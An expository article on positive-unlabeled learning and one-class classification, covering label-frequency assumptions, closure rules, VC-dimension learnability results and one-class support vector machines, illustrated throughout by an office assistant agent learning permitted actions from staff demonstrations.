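# Positive-Unlabeled Learning and One-Class Classification, and Their Use for Judging Which Agent Actions Are Permitted

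## Learning a category when only its members are marked

Positive-unlabeled (PU) learning and one-class classification are branches of machine learning used when there are examples of a category but no confirmed examples of anything outside it. Both aim to produce a classifier, a rule that labels a case as a "member" or "non-member" based on its description. PU learning trains the classifier on known members and a pool of cases nobody has labeled, while one-class classification uses only the known members. Such data are common in medicine, advertising and machine maintenance. They also arise with AI agents, programs that send emails or edit files on a person's behalf, when the only guide to what an agent may do is a record of actions people have demonstrated.

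### Why the missing negatives matter

In ordinary two-class learning, every training example includes both features x, the measurements that describe the case, and a class y, which is 1 for a positive (a member) and 0 for a negative (a non-member). *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2020) gives a table of four patients, two with diabetes and two without, whose features are age, family history of diabetes, fatigue, daily trips to the toilet and blurred vision. The PU version of the table keeps only one entry in the class column, the diagnosis of a 63-year-old with diabetes. The other three patients, a 34-year-old who also has diabetes and the two healthy patients, have question marks instead.

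Training means searching for a rule that makes few errors on the examples. On the full table, the rule "everyone has diabetes" gets two patients out of four wrong, which is a reason to discard it. If only the one known diabetic counts, the same rule makes no errors. Tax and Duin (2001), in *Uniform Object Generation for Optimizing One-class Classifiers*, state the general result that minimizing only the error on known members leads to a rule that accepts the complete feature space, meaning every case that anyone could describe. For an agent, that rule is "permit everything", and it fits the demonstrations perfectly no matter how many are added.

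The same problem can be seen geometrically. Two-class data constrain the boundary from both sides, but in one-class classification, as Tax and Duin put it, only one side of the boundary has support, and the data don't determine how tightly it should fit in any given direction.

Negative examples are often hard to collect. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, worked with a database of proteins involved in moving signals across cell membranes. They write that a biologist asked for proteins that are *not* involved could only answer "all other proteins". But some of those other proteins do belong in the database, and the purpose of the work was to find them. The team checked by hand 4,906 records from a general protein database that were not already in the specialized one, and found that 348 belonged there. Using all 4,906 as negatives would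 have mislabeled about 7% of them.

### Three kinds of training data

An invented case makes the differences concrete. An office assistant, a software agent, has a pool of 1,000 candidate actions: booking a room, forwarding a contract, emptying a shared folder and so on. The office would permit 600 of them and forbid the other 400. Staff have demonstrated 150 of the permitted ones and none of the forbidden ones. (Whether real demonstrations are so well behaved is a separate problem, and a serious one.)

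| Training data | What the office has on file | What counts against "permit everything" |
|---|---|---|
| Both classes labeled | 600 actions marked permitted, 400 marked forbidden | The 400 forbidden actions |
| Positives plus an unlabeled pool | 150 actions marked permitted, 850 unmarked | The unmarked pool, plus an assumption about how the 150 came to be marked |
| Positives alone | 150 actions marked permitted | An assumption about the shape or size of the permitted set |

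Learning a category is easiest with full labels, but a classifier trained on them can still mislabel objects unlike its training examples. *One-class classification* (Tax, 2001) gives the example of a classifier that sorts apples from pears. It has to assign every object to one of the two classes, so it may label an unusual apple as a pear. A one-class classifier draws a boundary around its training examples and can reject an object that falls outside it.

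Medical records are a standard source of positive and unlabeled data. As Bekker and Davis explain, a record lists the diseases a doctor has diagnosed and usually omits the ones the patient does not have. A patient without a diabetes diagnosis may not have diabetes, or may have it but never have seen a doctor. Clicks on advertisements provide the same kind of data. A click marks an advertisement as interesting to that user, but a missing click is only weak evidence of a lack of interest, because people click less on interesting advertisements that are badly placed on the page.

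Equipment monitoring, Tax and Duin's own example, typically provides only positive examples, because readings from a working machine cost almost nothing to collect, while getting readings from a faulty one may mean destroying the machine.

### How a positive gets its label

Elkan and Noto formalized the PU setting with one extra variable, the label indicator s, which is 1 if a case is labeled and 0 if it is not. Only positives are ever labeled, so P(s = 1 | x, y = 0) = 0. An unlabeled case may be negative, or it may be a positive that nobody marked.

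The class prior π is the share of positives in the population, P(y = 1). For the office assistant it is 600/1,000, or 0.6. The label frequency c is the share of positives that carry a label, P(s = 1 | y = 1), which comes to 150/600, or 0.25. A case has a label only if it is positive and someone then picked it out, and so, when the labeled and unlabeled cases come from a single pool,

P(s = 1) = cπ.

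With the office's numbers this is 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15, the 150 labels among 1,000 actions.

The office can calculate 0.15 from the number of labels, but it cannot determine either factor from that number alone. It would have the same 150 labels if all 1,000 actions in the pool were permitted and staff had demonstrated 15% of them, or if exactly 150 were permitted and staff had demonstrated every one. "Permit everything" would be correct in the first case, while in the second every action that nobody has demonstrated would be forbidden. If the office knew either c or π, it could divide 0.15 by that value to get the other.

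Some positives may also be more likely to be labeled than others. The propensity e(x) = P(s = 1 | x, y = 1) is the chance that a positive with features x gets a label, and c is the average of e(x) over all positives. Suppose the office permits 200 calendar actions and 400 file actions, and staff demonstrated 100 of the calendar actions and 50 of the file actions. The propensity is then 0.5 for calendar actions and 0.125 for file actions, and c is still 0.25. But calendar actions make up two thirds of the demonstrations and only one third of what the office permits. In the general formula given by Bekker and Davis, the density of labeled cases at x equals the density of positives at x multiplied by e(x)/c. Many PU methods avoid this distortion by assuming that e(x) = c for every positive, which is called the "selected completely at random" (SCAR) assumption.

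### One sample or two

So far the labeled positives have come from the same pool as the unlabeled cases. This is the one-sample setting, which Bekker and Davis call the single-training-set scenario. Examples include clicks on advertisements and surveys in which some smokers deny that they smoke. In the two-sample setting, or case-control scenario, the positives come from a separate sample. For example, the office might record 150 demonstrations in a training session and independently log 1,000 candidate actions from ordinary work.

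The difference looks like bookkeeping, but it changes what the unlabeled data represent. In the two-sample setting the unlabeled pool is a fair sample of the population, so the expected share of permitted actions in it is π, or 60%. In the one-sample setting the pool consists of leftovers, because the labeled positives have gone from it. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, give the share of positives that remains as

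(1 − c)π / (1 − cπ).

For the office, that is 450 permitted actions out of 850, or about 53%. The gap widens as staff label more of the permitted actions. If staff had demonstrated 540 of the 600 permitted actions, 60 of the 460 leftover actions would be permitted, or about 13%.

An algorithm built for one setting can perform poorly in the other. Many two-sample methods weight the unlabeled cases on the assumption that these cases are representative of the population. Wang and colleagues found that such methods performed significantly worse on one-sample data without a correction to the weights. They also found that researchers had mostly tested in the one-sample setting without making this correction, so many published comparisons were unfair to two-sample methods.

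Elkan and Noto point out that the one-sample setting carries strictly more information than the two-sample setting, because the fraction of cases with labels measures P(s = 1), and hence cπ. With two separate samples, the number of labeled positives reflects how many the collector had time to gather. For example, an office could double its demonstrations by holding a second training session, without changing what it permits.

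Collecting positives separately does not guarantee that they are typical, either. In the formal set-up of *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (2025), the labeled positives come from their own distribution, which may differ from that of the positives in the population. Bekker and Davis give an example where a mismatch seems likely. A study that predicts socioeconomic status from health records might take its positives from health centers in upper-class neighborhoods, which would leave out well-off patients who live elsewhere.

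### Two errors with different costs

A classifier can fail in two ways. A false acceptance is a negative that it classifies as positive, which for the assistant means a forbidden action let through. A false rejection is a positive that it classifies as negative, a permitted action blocked. (Anomaly detection often attaches the word "positive" to the alarm, so its "false positive" is a false rejection in these terms.)

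One crude rule for the office, "permit everything," makes 400 false acceptances and no false rejections. Another, "permit only what staff have demonstrated," makes no false acceptances and 450 false rejections. If all errors count equally, "permit everything" is the better rule. That ranking is absurd if one of the 400 false acceptances sends the payroll file to a stranger, while a blocked action usually takes somebody a few seconds to approve by hand. If a false acceptance counts ten times as much as a false rejection, the totals become 4,000 and 450.

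Which error is worse depends on the application. In diabetes screening, a false rejection is probably worse, because it leaves a sick person untreated, while a false acceptance sends a healthy person for another blood test. For agents, false acceptances are usually the greater concern. Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, required that a learned rule never accept a non-member, but allowed it to reject a small fraction of true members. Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues (2026), in *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?*, defend this one-sided standard for applications in which false acceptances are substantially worse than false rejections.

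The two errors also differ in how easily anyone can measure them. Hold back some demonstrations, count how many the finished rule blocks, and the result estimates the false rejection rate, provided that the demonstrations are typical of permitted actions. No similar count exists for false acceptances, because there are no known negatives to try. An unlabeled pool offers a way around this. Liu, Lee and colleagues, in *Partially Supervised Classification of Text Documents*, rewrote the overall probability of error so that negatives drop out of it:

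P(error) = P(accept) − π + 2π × (false rejection rate).

"Permit everything" accepts every case and rejects no positives, which gives 1 − 0.6 + 0 = 0.4. The demonstrations-only rule accepts 15% of cases and rejects 75% of the positives, which gives 0.15 − 0.6 + 0.9 = 0.45. Both match the counts above. Since π is a constant, a learner can look for rules that accept the known positives and choose the one that accepts the fewest unlabeled cases. This criterion penalizes "permit everything." However, the formula counts both errors equally. An office more concerned about false acceptances than false rejections would have to reweight it, and the value of π would then matter.

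### A short history

Hanneke and colleagues trace learning from positive examples back to Gold's 1967 model of language learning, and the review *One-Class Classification* (2013) covers a 1975 paper by Minter on "single-class classification" in remote sensing. Valiant's 1984 paper is known as the origin of modern learning theory, which usually supplies examples of both classes, but its learner received only positives and a routine that answered whether a given case was a member. The name "one-class classifier" was in use by the early 1990s, when Moya applied it to neural networks in *Constrained neural network architectures for target recognition*. In 1998, Denis's *PAC Learning from Positive Statistical Queries* showed that learning from positives requires extra information about the underlying distribution, and defined a model that adds unlabeled examples. Letouzey, Denis and Gilleron presented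 an algorithm in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Examples* (2000), and Liu and colleagues applied the approach to text documents in 2002. The term "PU learning" dates from the same few years. Theorists are still working on the basic questions. *Active learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (Mansouri, Zilles and Ben-David, 2026) analyzes a learner that can request labels for cases it chooses but receives one only if the case is positive and a coin flip succeeds. Exactly which families of categories are learnable under Valiant's original rules was unknown until 2026, when Hanneke and colleagues answered the question for finite sets of possible cases.

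## What can be learned from positive examples alone

Without an unlabeled pool, a learner can rule out "permit everything" only by assuming something about the permitted set. In learning theory, this assumption takes the form of a hypothesis class, the set of candidate rules from which the learner chooses. Each rule, or hypothesis, specifies which cases to accept, and the target is the one that is right about every case. Some classes are easy to learn from positive examples alone, but others are impossible to learn this way, including a few of the simplest in the field.

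### The closure rule

Suppose an office describes each email its assistant might send by the number of recipients and the size of the attachment in megabytes. The office permits an email when both numbers fall between limits that the assistant doesn't know. Such a rule is a rectangle in the plane with sides parallel to the axes. Staff demonstrate one email to 2 people with 1 MB attached, one to 5 people with 8 MB, and one to 12 people with 3 MB. Many rectangles contain all three points. If limits can be infinite, the largest is the whole plane, which again permits everything. The smallest runs from 2 to 12 recipients and from 1 to 8 MB.

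The closure of a sample is the set of cases that every hypothesis consistent with the observed positives accepts. For a sample S and a hypothesis class H,

closure(S) = the intersection of all h in H that contain S.

For rectangles, the closure is the smallest rectangle that contains the sample, and the closure rule accepts everything inside it and rejects everything else. The rule accepts an email to 10 people with 7 MB attached, although nobody demonstrated one like it, because any rectangle that contains the three demonstrations also contains that email. It rejects an email to 13 people, which the office may well permit, because some rectangle that contains the demonstrations leaves it out.

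If the target is in the hypothesis class, the closure rule never makes a false acceptance. The target contains every observed positive, so it is one of the sets being intersected, and the intersection must lie inside it. *CS 395T Computational Learning Theory* (2005), a set of lecture notes from a Texas course, makes this point for rectangles. The tightest rectangle around the positives lies inside the target, so it classifies every negative correctly. This holds for any number of demonstrations, however staff picked them.

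False rejections do depend on the sample. Assume that the demonstrations are independent draws from the emails the office permits. Along the inside of each side of the true rectangle, mark off a strip just wide enough to hold a share ε/4 of the permitted emails. If at least one demonstration lands in each strip, the smallest rectangle reaches into all four, and whatever it misses lies within the strips, so it rejects at most a share ε of the permitted emails. The chance that n draws all miss a particular strip is at most (1 − ε/4)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−εn/4). The chance that they miss at least one of the four is at most four times that. To keep this below δ, it is enough that

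n ≥ (4/ε) ln(4/δ).

With ε = δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 80 × ln 80, or about 350.6, so 351 demonstrations give a false rejection rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence. Halving ε to 0.025 doubles the requirement to 702, but cutting δ tenfold to 0.005 raises it only to 535. Ten features give 20 sides, so the same argument uses 20 strips and requires 2,397 demonstrations using the original ε and δ.

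All of this depends on the target being a rectangle. Suppose the office also forbids sending more than 5 MB to more than 8 people. All three demonstrations comply with this limit, but the closure rule still accepts the email to 10 people with 7 MB, which violates it. More demonstrations cannot fix this, because adding points to a sample never shrinks its closure. Nobody could detect the mistake from the data either, because any set of permitted emails fits inside some rectangle.

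### Why half-planes fail

A half-plane is everything on one side of a straight line. For example, an office rule that permits any email for which a weighted sum of recipients and megabytes is under some limit describes a half-plane. A half-plane looks simpler than a rectangle because specifying it takes two numbers and a choice of side, rather than four numbers.

For half-planes, the closure of a sample is its convex hull, the shape a rubber band makes when stretched around the points. This is because some line separates any point outside the hull from the hull, so some consistent half-plane excludes that point. Like any closure, the hull makes no false acceptances, but its false rejections may never decrease. If the positives lie evenly around a circle, the hull of 50 of them touches the circle only at those 50 points, so the closure rule rejects every other positive, and even with 50,000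 demonstrations it still rejects practically all of them.

A learner that accepts more than the hull also fails. An example with 1,000 points on a circle, 50 demonstrations and two hypothetical offices shows why.

- The first office permits all 1,000 points, and they come up equally often. A learner does well here only if it accepts most of the 950 or more points that it has not seen.
- The second office forbids a single point x, which is possible because a line can slice any one point off a circle. Demonstrations come evenly from the other 999, but in ordinary work x makes up half of all cases.

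Fifty demonstrations from the second office look just like fifty from the first, and x is one more point that the learner has not seen. A learner that accepts most unseen points will accept x for most choices of x, and will then be wrong half the time. A larger sample doesn't help, because the circle can hold more points. The same argument applies to 50,000 demonstrations if the circle has a million points.

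Rectangles don't have this problem. A rectangle that contains all the other points on the circle must also contain x, unless x is the topmost, bottommost, leftmost or rightmost point. Only a point in one of these four positions could be forbidden while all the others are permitted, which is why four strips were enough in the argument above.

### Which classes are learnable

The usual measure of a class's flexibility is its VC dimension, the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. It is 4 for axis-parallel rectangles and 3 for half-planes. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues showed in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (1989) that a class is learnable from positive and negative examples if and only if its VC dimension is finite. Rectangles and half-planes are therefore both learnable when both labels are available.

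A class is learnable from positive examples alone if and only if the class of all finite intersections of its hypotheses has finite VC dimension. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) traces this theorem to Gereb-Graus's 1989 thesis. Shvaytser (1990), in *A Necessary Condition for Learning from Positive Examples*, and Kivinen (1995) reached the corresponding result for learners that must never accept a negative example. Kivinen also bounded the number of examples needed.

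The two cases above illustrate the theorem. Two overlapping rectangles intersect in a rectangle, so the intersection class is no more flexible than the original, and the closure rule succeeds. Half-planes, however, intersect in convex polygons, which can pick out any subset of the points on a circle, however many points there are, so the VC dimension of the intersection class is infinite. In general, if intersections can pick out every subset of some set of points, then for each point in the set some hypothesis accepts all the others and excludes that one, which is all that the trap with the two offices requires.

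In the worst case, a short list of permissions can be learned from demonstrations, but even one prohibition cannot. If an office permits either everything or everything except one action, the class of possible rules has VC dimension 1, the lowest possible for a class with more than one hypothesis. But the intersections of these rules include every finite list of prohibitions, so no number of demonstrations is enough to learn the class. If the office's rule is instead a list of at most 20 permitted actions, the intersection of two such lists is another such list, so the VC dimension stays at 20 and the class is learnable. The closure here is usually the set of demonstrated actions, so "permit only what staff have demonstrated" is the correct rule.

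Many other natural classes cannot be learned from a reasonable number of positive examples. Shvaytser used the necessary condition to show this for several types of logical formula, the majority function, and a neural network with only one threshold unit.

These impossibility results allow for any distribution of cases, including contrived ones like the second office's, where half the cases fell on one point. Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis, in a 2026 paper that Ben-David and colleagues review, assume that the unknown distribution is mildly smooth and can then learn every class of finite VC dimension, including half-planes. An unlabeled pool would also help by showing where cases fall, and *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples* gives sample bounds for learners that have one. Gold's 1967 model of language learning instead relaxed the standard for successful learning by letting the number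 of examples depend on the target and on the order in which the examples arrive.

### When the answer must belong to the class

The convex hull is not a half-plane, so a learner that outputs it is using a hypothesis from outside the class. Theorists call a learner proper if its output always belongs to the class, and improper otherwise. An office might want a proper learner so that the learned rule has the same form as the rules it writes itself. Requiring a proper learner changes which classes are learnable from positive examples alone, but not which are learnable from both positive and negative examples. With both labels, if a class is learnable, any hypothesis from the class that fits a large enough sample is sufficient.

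Ben-David and colleagues show this with just three possible cases. Suppose an office assistant may book rooms and do exactly one other job, either paying invoices or posting announcements, and every demonstration is a room booking. The closure contains only room bookings, and an improper learner can safely output that. A proper learner has to add one of the other jobs, with no evidence about which. If it adds invoices, the office may forbid them, and if half the cases that come up are invoices, the learner will be wrong on half the cases. Choosing by coin flip still leaves a 50% chance of that error.

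In 1987, Natarajan proved that a class can be properly learned with no false acceptances if and only if it has finite VC dimension and contains the closure of every sample. *A New PAC Bound for Intersection-Closed Concept Classes* shows that, for a finite set of possible cases, a class contains every sample's closure if and only if it contains the intersection of any two overlapping hypotheses, as the class of rectangles does. Natarajan also conjectured that the same condition is still necessary when a proper learner may make a few false acceptances.

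In June 2026 Ben-David and colleagues proved the conjecture false. In their counterexample, the cases are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the hypotheses are {1}, {2}, and {1, 2, i} for every i from 3 upward. If the sample consists of many 1s and many 2s, the target must be {1, 2, i} for some i that is rare among the positives or missing from them, but the sample doesn't show which i. The closure is {1, 2}, which is not in the class.

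The learner picks i at random from, say, 400 candidates and outputs the rule {1, 2, i}, which accepts everything in the sample plus one extra case, probably a forbidden one. But the chance of picking any particular forbidden case is at most 1 in 400, so the expected share of cases that the rule wrongly accepts is at most 0.25%. By Markov's inequality, which limits how often a nonnegative quantity can greatly exceed its average, that share exceeds 5% with probability at most 0.25/5, or 5%.

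The general condition behind this trick is uniform exterior separability. For every tolerance η > 0, there must be a number M that works for every sample. That is, given any sample that fits the class, one can list M consistent hypotheses such that no case outside the closure appears in more than a fraction η of them. In the counterexample, the list is {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4} and so on, and each outside case appears in it at most once. The three-case office fails the condition because it has only two consistent hypotheses, so one of the two outside jobs must appear in at least half of any list. Ben-David and colleagues proved that a class is properly learnable from positives if and only if it has finite VC dimension and satisfies this condition.

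In one direction of the proof, the learner draws a hypothesis at random from the list. The hypothesis fits the sample, so finite VC dimension limits its false rejections. Every negative lies outside the closure, so the learner accepts each with probability at most η, and its average false acceptance rate is also at most η. The other direction starts with a successful learner and a fixed sample. Any case outside the closure could be the forbidden one, and could make up half of all cases, without changing the positives the learner receives. The learner must therefore rarely accept any one of these cases, so its random outputs already have the required spread. The rest of the proof reduces those outputs to a list of limited length.

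For deciding what an agent may do, the randomized rule's guarantee is weaker than the closure rule's. The randomized rule nearly always accepts some forbidden action, but that action is unlikely to be one that comes up often. This guarantee assumes that the mix of cases doesn't depend on which rule the learner chose. The bound would offer no protection against someone who could inspect the finished rule and then submit the forbidden action it accepts.

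### Coin flips and set theory

Learning some classes from positive examples alone requires a learner that makes random choices. Take the hypotheses {1, a} for every a from 2 upward, and suppose that every positive the learner sees is a 1. A deterministic learner gets the same sample whatever the target is, so it always returns the same answer, say {1, 7}. If the target is {1, 8} and half of all cases are 7s, it is wrong half the time, however large the sample. A learner with nine coin flips can choose among 512 candidates, so any given negative case has at most a 1 in 512 chance of being accepted. Ben-David and colleagues showed that a few flips are enough in general. The number grows roughly with the VC dimension and with the logarithm of 1/(εδ).

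A deterministic learner can sometimes use the sample itself as a source of randomness, in place of a coin. For the class that refuted Natarajan's conjecture, it can count the 1s in its sample and use the count as i. The count varies from sample to sample, so no particular i comes up often. When nearly all the examples are 1s, the count is too predictable, so the learner outputs {1} instead, even if this means rejecting a few 2s in the sample. Ben-David and colleagues proved that any deterministic proper learner for this class must sometimes reject positives it has observed.

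The standard axioms of mathematics, known as ZFC, don't always settle whether a class has a deterministic proper learner. *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra, November 2026) describes a class of VC dimension 2 for which, if the axioms are consistent, nobody can prove from them that such a learner exists or that none does, though a randomized learner provably exists.

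The class is built from a huge set A and an infinite list of extra points called markers. Each hypothesis is either a single point or all of A plus one marker. If the sample contains two or more different points of A, its closure is A, which is not a hypothesis. A single point would reject most of the positives when they are spread out. The learner must therefore answer with A plus some marker, and must vary the marker so that it doesn't keep accepting the same forbidden one. A learner that can't randomize has to compute the marker from the sample.

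Whether it can do so depends on the size of A. If A has no more points than the real number line, the learner can place the points of A on the line, find a fraction that splits the sample into two sizable groups, and convert that fraction and the count on one side into the number of a marker. This is impossible if A is vastly larger, because the Erdős–Rado theorem, an infinite version of Ramsey's theorem about unavoidable patterns, then guarantees an infinite part of A on which the learner gives the same answer for every repeat-free sample of a given size. (GPT-6-Pro, an OpenAI model, suggested using the theorem here.) The paper sets the size of A to ℵ_ω, the smallest infinite size with infinitely many infinite sizes below it. The axioms don't determine whether the learner exists in this case, because they allow both a real line larger than ℵ_ω, which makes the learner possible, and an ℵ_ω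 large enough for the Erdős–Rado argument, which rules it out.

This does not matter for software, because every action that an agent could describe in a finite piece of text belongs to a countable set, whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. For countable sets, and for some much larger ones, Ben-David and colleagues proved within the standard axioms that a deterministic proper learner exists if and only if the class has finite VC dimension, satisfies uniform exterior separability, and contains the closure of each point that some hypothesis accepts.

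### Asking whether a case is positive

Valiant's 1984 learner was not allowed to accept any negative case, but it could also query whether any case it chose was positive. For an agent, a query would mean asking a person whether an action is permitted. Each case was a string of d yes-or-no features, so there were 2^d possible cases. Valiant required the number of examples and queries to grow no faster than a polynomial in d, because a learner with unlimited queries could check every case.

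The characterization that Hanneke and colleagues found in 2026 uses a kind of certificate for a sample of positives. The certificate is a series of questions and their answers, where each question may depend on the earlier answers. The answers certify the sample if every hypothesis that agrees with them accepts all of it, so the sample rules out no further hypotheses. A family of classes is learnable in Valiant's model if and only if every sample of positives that fits the class has a certificate whose length is polynomial in d.

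When such certificates exist, the learner can draw a sample, ask the certifying questions, and output the closure of all the hypotheses that agree with the answers. The target is among those hypotheses, so there are no false acceptances. The false rejection rate is low because there are few possible outputs, and a rule from a small collection is unlikely to fit a large sample by luck. Each question concerns one of 2^d cases and has two possible answers, so q questions can produce at most 2^((d+1)q) different records. With certificates of length q, the learner needs roughly (dq + ln(1/δ))/ε positives.

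Questions make more classes learnable here, whereas in most models they only reduce the number of examples or the computing time needed. They still don't help when an office forbids one unknown action. After 1,000 questions, all answered "yes", the forbidden action could be any action that the learner has neither seen in the sample nor asked about. The learner may then accept only the actions it has seen or asked about, which are a tiny fraction of a long enough list.

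Half-planes, on the other hand, do become learnable. The method of Hanneke and colleagues in the plane goes like this:

1. Draw the convex hull of the positive examples.
2. At one corner of the hull, extend the two edges that meet there to form a wedge, then add a third line to make a triangle that encloses the whole hull.
3. Ask about the triangle's three corners. If all three are positive, output the triangle. Otherwise, move on to the next corner of the hull.

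A half-plane that contains three points contains the triangle they form, so if all three corners are positive, the whole triangle is positive and the output makes no false acceptances. The search must succeed because a copy of the hidden boundary line, slid toward the hull, first touches it at a corner. The wedge at that corner opens away from the boundary, and the third line can close the wedge without crossing the boundary. False rejections are also limited, because the output is always a triangle and triangles have finite VC dimension, whereas a convex hull can have any number of corners. The method therefore works even when the positives lie around a circle, where the hull failed.

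With d numerical features instead of two, the half-plane becomes a half-space and the triangle becomes its d-dimensional counterpart, with d + 1 corners. Trying every candidate would take far too many questions, but a more efficient search reduces the number to roughly d³ log(1/(εδ)). The number of positive examples grows roughly as d²/ε.

The method depends on asking about points that may look nothing like any observed case, because the corners of the triangle usually lie outside the hull. When every feature is yes or no, those points may not exist. Hanneke and colleagues proved that half-spaces are not learnable in that setting, even when the learner can ask questions. For each combination of feature values, some half-space excludes only that combination, so the problem includes the earlier example of the office with a single unknown prohibition.

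## One-class support vector machines

No learner can reliably find the right half-space from positive examples alone, so the one-class support vector machine chooses one by a fixed rule and relies on that rule suiting the data. It looks for a half-space that contains nearly all the positives and whose boundary is as far as possible from the origin. *Support Vector Method for Novelty Detection* (Schölkopf, Williamson and colleagues, 2000) gives a short version of the method, and *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution* (Schölkopf, Platt and colleagues, 2001) gives the full account.

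### Separating the positives from the origin

The three emails from the rectangle example, to 2, 5 and 12 people with 1, 8 and 3 MB attached, show why the method needs a further step. The origin is an email to nobody with nothing attached. The line that separates all three emails from the origin and lies farthest from it passes through the first email. The resulting rule permits an email if twice the number of recipients plus the number of megabytes is at least 5. It permits an email to 10,000 people with 500 MB attached, and blocks a 1 MB email to one person.

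A flat boundary in the original features is plainly too crude here. The method therefore maps each case x to a point Φ(x) in a new space, usually with many more dimensions, where a flat boundary can correspond to a closed curve around the original data. A kernel k(x, x′) is a function that computes the inner product Φ(x)·Φ(x′) directly from the original features, so that nobody has to work out the new coordinates. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel,

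k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / s²),

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two cases and s is the kernel width. The kernel measures similarity. It equals 1 for identical cases and falls toward 0 as they move apart, and s sets how quickly it falls.

Given n positives x₁, …, xₙ, the machine solves this problem, known as the primal:

minimize ½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/(νn)) Σᵢ ξᵢ

subject to w·Φ(xᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every i.

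The vector w is perpendicular to the boundary and ρ is the threshold, so the finished rule accepts x when w·Φ(x) ≥ ρ. The distance from the boundary to the origin is the margin, ρ/‖w‖. To see why the first two terms favor a large margin, fix a direction for w and call the margin in that direction m. If w has length t, then ρ = tm, and ½t² − tm is smallest at t = m, where it equals −½m². A larger margin gives a lower total. (In the email example, w = (2, 1) and ρ = 5.)

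The slack ξᵢ is the amount by which the i-th positive falls short of the threshold. Without slack, one mistaken demonstration could move the boundary far toward the origin. The user chooses ν, a number between 0 and 1, to set how heavily slack is penalized. A smaller ν means a larger penalty for leaving a positive outside the boundary.

The next step attaches a multiplier αᵢ ≥ 0 to each positive's main constraint and another, βᵢ ≥ 0, to the requirement that its slack not be negative. At the optimum, the derivatives with respect to w, ρ and ξᵢ must vanish, which gives

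w = Σᵢ αᵢΦ(xᵢ), Σᵢ αᵢ = 1, and αᵢ + βᵢ = 1/(νn).

Substituting these back leaves the dual problem, in which only the weights αᵢ remain:

minimize ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

subject to 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ 1/(νn) and Σᵢ αᵢ = 1.

Since the weights sum to 1, w is a weighted average of the mapped positives, and the dual finds the average closest to the origin when no single positive may have a weight above 1/(νn). The decision function is

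f(x) = sgn(Σᵢ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x) − ρ),

where +1 means accept and −1 means reject. The sum is the score of x, its weighted similarity to the positives. Only positives with αᵢ > 0 affect it, and these are the support vectors. A support vector whose weight is below the cap lies exactly on the boundary, so its own score gives ρ.

### What the origin stands for

An ordinary support vector machine places its boundary between two groups of examples. The one-class version has only one group, so it places the boundary between that group and the origin.

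With a Gaussian kernel, every case has similarity 1 to itself, so every Φ(x) has length 1 and the mapped cases all lie on a sphere around the origin. Any two of them have a positive inner product, which guarantees that a flat boundary can separate the whole sample from the origin. A case far from every positive has a similarity close to 0 to each of them, so its score is close to the origin's score of 0. The origin is therefore, in effect, a case unlike any that has been demonstrated.

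This assumes that negatives look unlike positives, which is a strong assumption for permissions. Suppose someone sends the payroll file, 1 MB, to two strangers. This email has the same number of recipients and megabytes as the first demonstration, so no setting of ν or s can separate the two. Adding a feature for whether the recipients work outside the company makes the emails distinguishable, but if the feature takes the value 0 or 1, it moves the payroll email no farther from the demonstration than one extra recipient would. The method cannot learn that one difference matters more than the other.

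### What ν controls

The constraints on the weights give the parameter ν an exact meaning. A training positive counts as an outlier if it falls on the wrong side of the boundary, so that ξᵢ > 0.

- An outlier's slack is above zero, so the constraint ξᵢ ≥ 0 has no effect on it and βᵢ = 0. Its weight is therefore at the cap, 1/(νn). The weights sum to 1, so at most νn positives can be at the cap, and there are at most νn outliers.
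- Each support vector contributes at most 1/(νn) to a total of 1, so there must be at least νn support vectors.

With 500 demonstrations and ν = 0.05, νn is 25, so no demonstration's weight can exceed 1/25, or 0.04. For any kernel and any set of 500 demonstrations, the trained rule blocks at most 25 of them and has at least 25 support vectors.

For new positives, the guarantee holds only in the limit. *Calibration of One-Class SVM for MV set estimation* (2015) states that the probability that the rule accepts a fresh draw from the same distribution converges to 1 − ν as the sample grows. The theorem requires a distribution that never gives exactly the same case twice, but office work does repeat cases exactly. If all 500 demonstrations were the same room booking, the rule would accept every one, and the share of outliers would stay at zero however many more identical bookings arrived.

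The 2001 paper tested the method on handwritten digits from the US Postal Service, with zeros as the positives and a Gaussian kernel. At ν = 0.5, 50% of the training zeros became support vectors and 49% were outliers. The rule accepted 44% of new zeros and no other digits. At ν = 0.05, 6% of the training zeros became support vectors and 3% were outliers, and the rule accepted 91% of new zeros and 7% of other digits. In both cases, the share of support vectors was at least ν and the share of outliers at most ν, as the bounds require. The bound on outliers applies only to the training sample, and at ν = 0.05 the rule rejected 9% of new zeros, compared with 3% of training zeros.

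The false acceptance rates of 0% and 7% depend on those digits and were not set by ν, since the proof above does not cover negatives. Dhar and Cherkassky (2019), in *Single Class Universum-SVM*, argue that using the method to minimize false acceptances is fundamentally flawed, because the negatives come from a completely unknown distribution. Their digit experiment illustrates the problem. They trained on 1,000 zeros from MNIST, a standard set of digit images, using a linear kernel, which leaves the features unchanged.

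| | ν ≈ 0.004 | ν ≈ 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| New zeros rejected | 1.8% | 6.5% |
| Ones accepted | 4.1% | 1.5% |
| Twos accepted | 79% | 54% |
| Threes to nines accepted | 69% | 43% |

Raising ν tightened the boundary and so reduced false acceptances of every kind. But at both settings, the false acceptance rate depended far more on the digit being tested than on ν. The rule rarely accepted ones, so a test using only ones would have made it look much better than it was.

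Dhar and Cherkassky address this problem by adding examples from the same field that are known not to be positives, even if they are not the negatives that will appear in use. At the lower ν, adding 1,000 examples of the digit one reduced acceptance of threes to nines from 69% to 56% without changing the rejection of new zeros. Adding twos instead left acceptance at 69%, probably because twos look too much like zeros. At the higher ν, neither ones nor twos helped.

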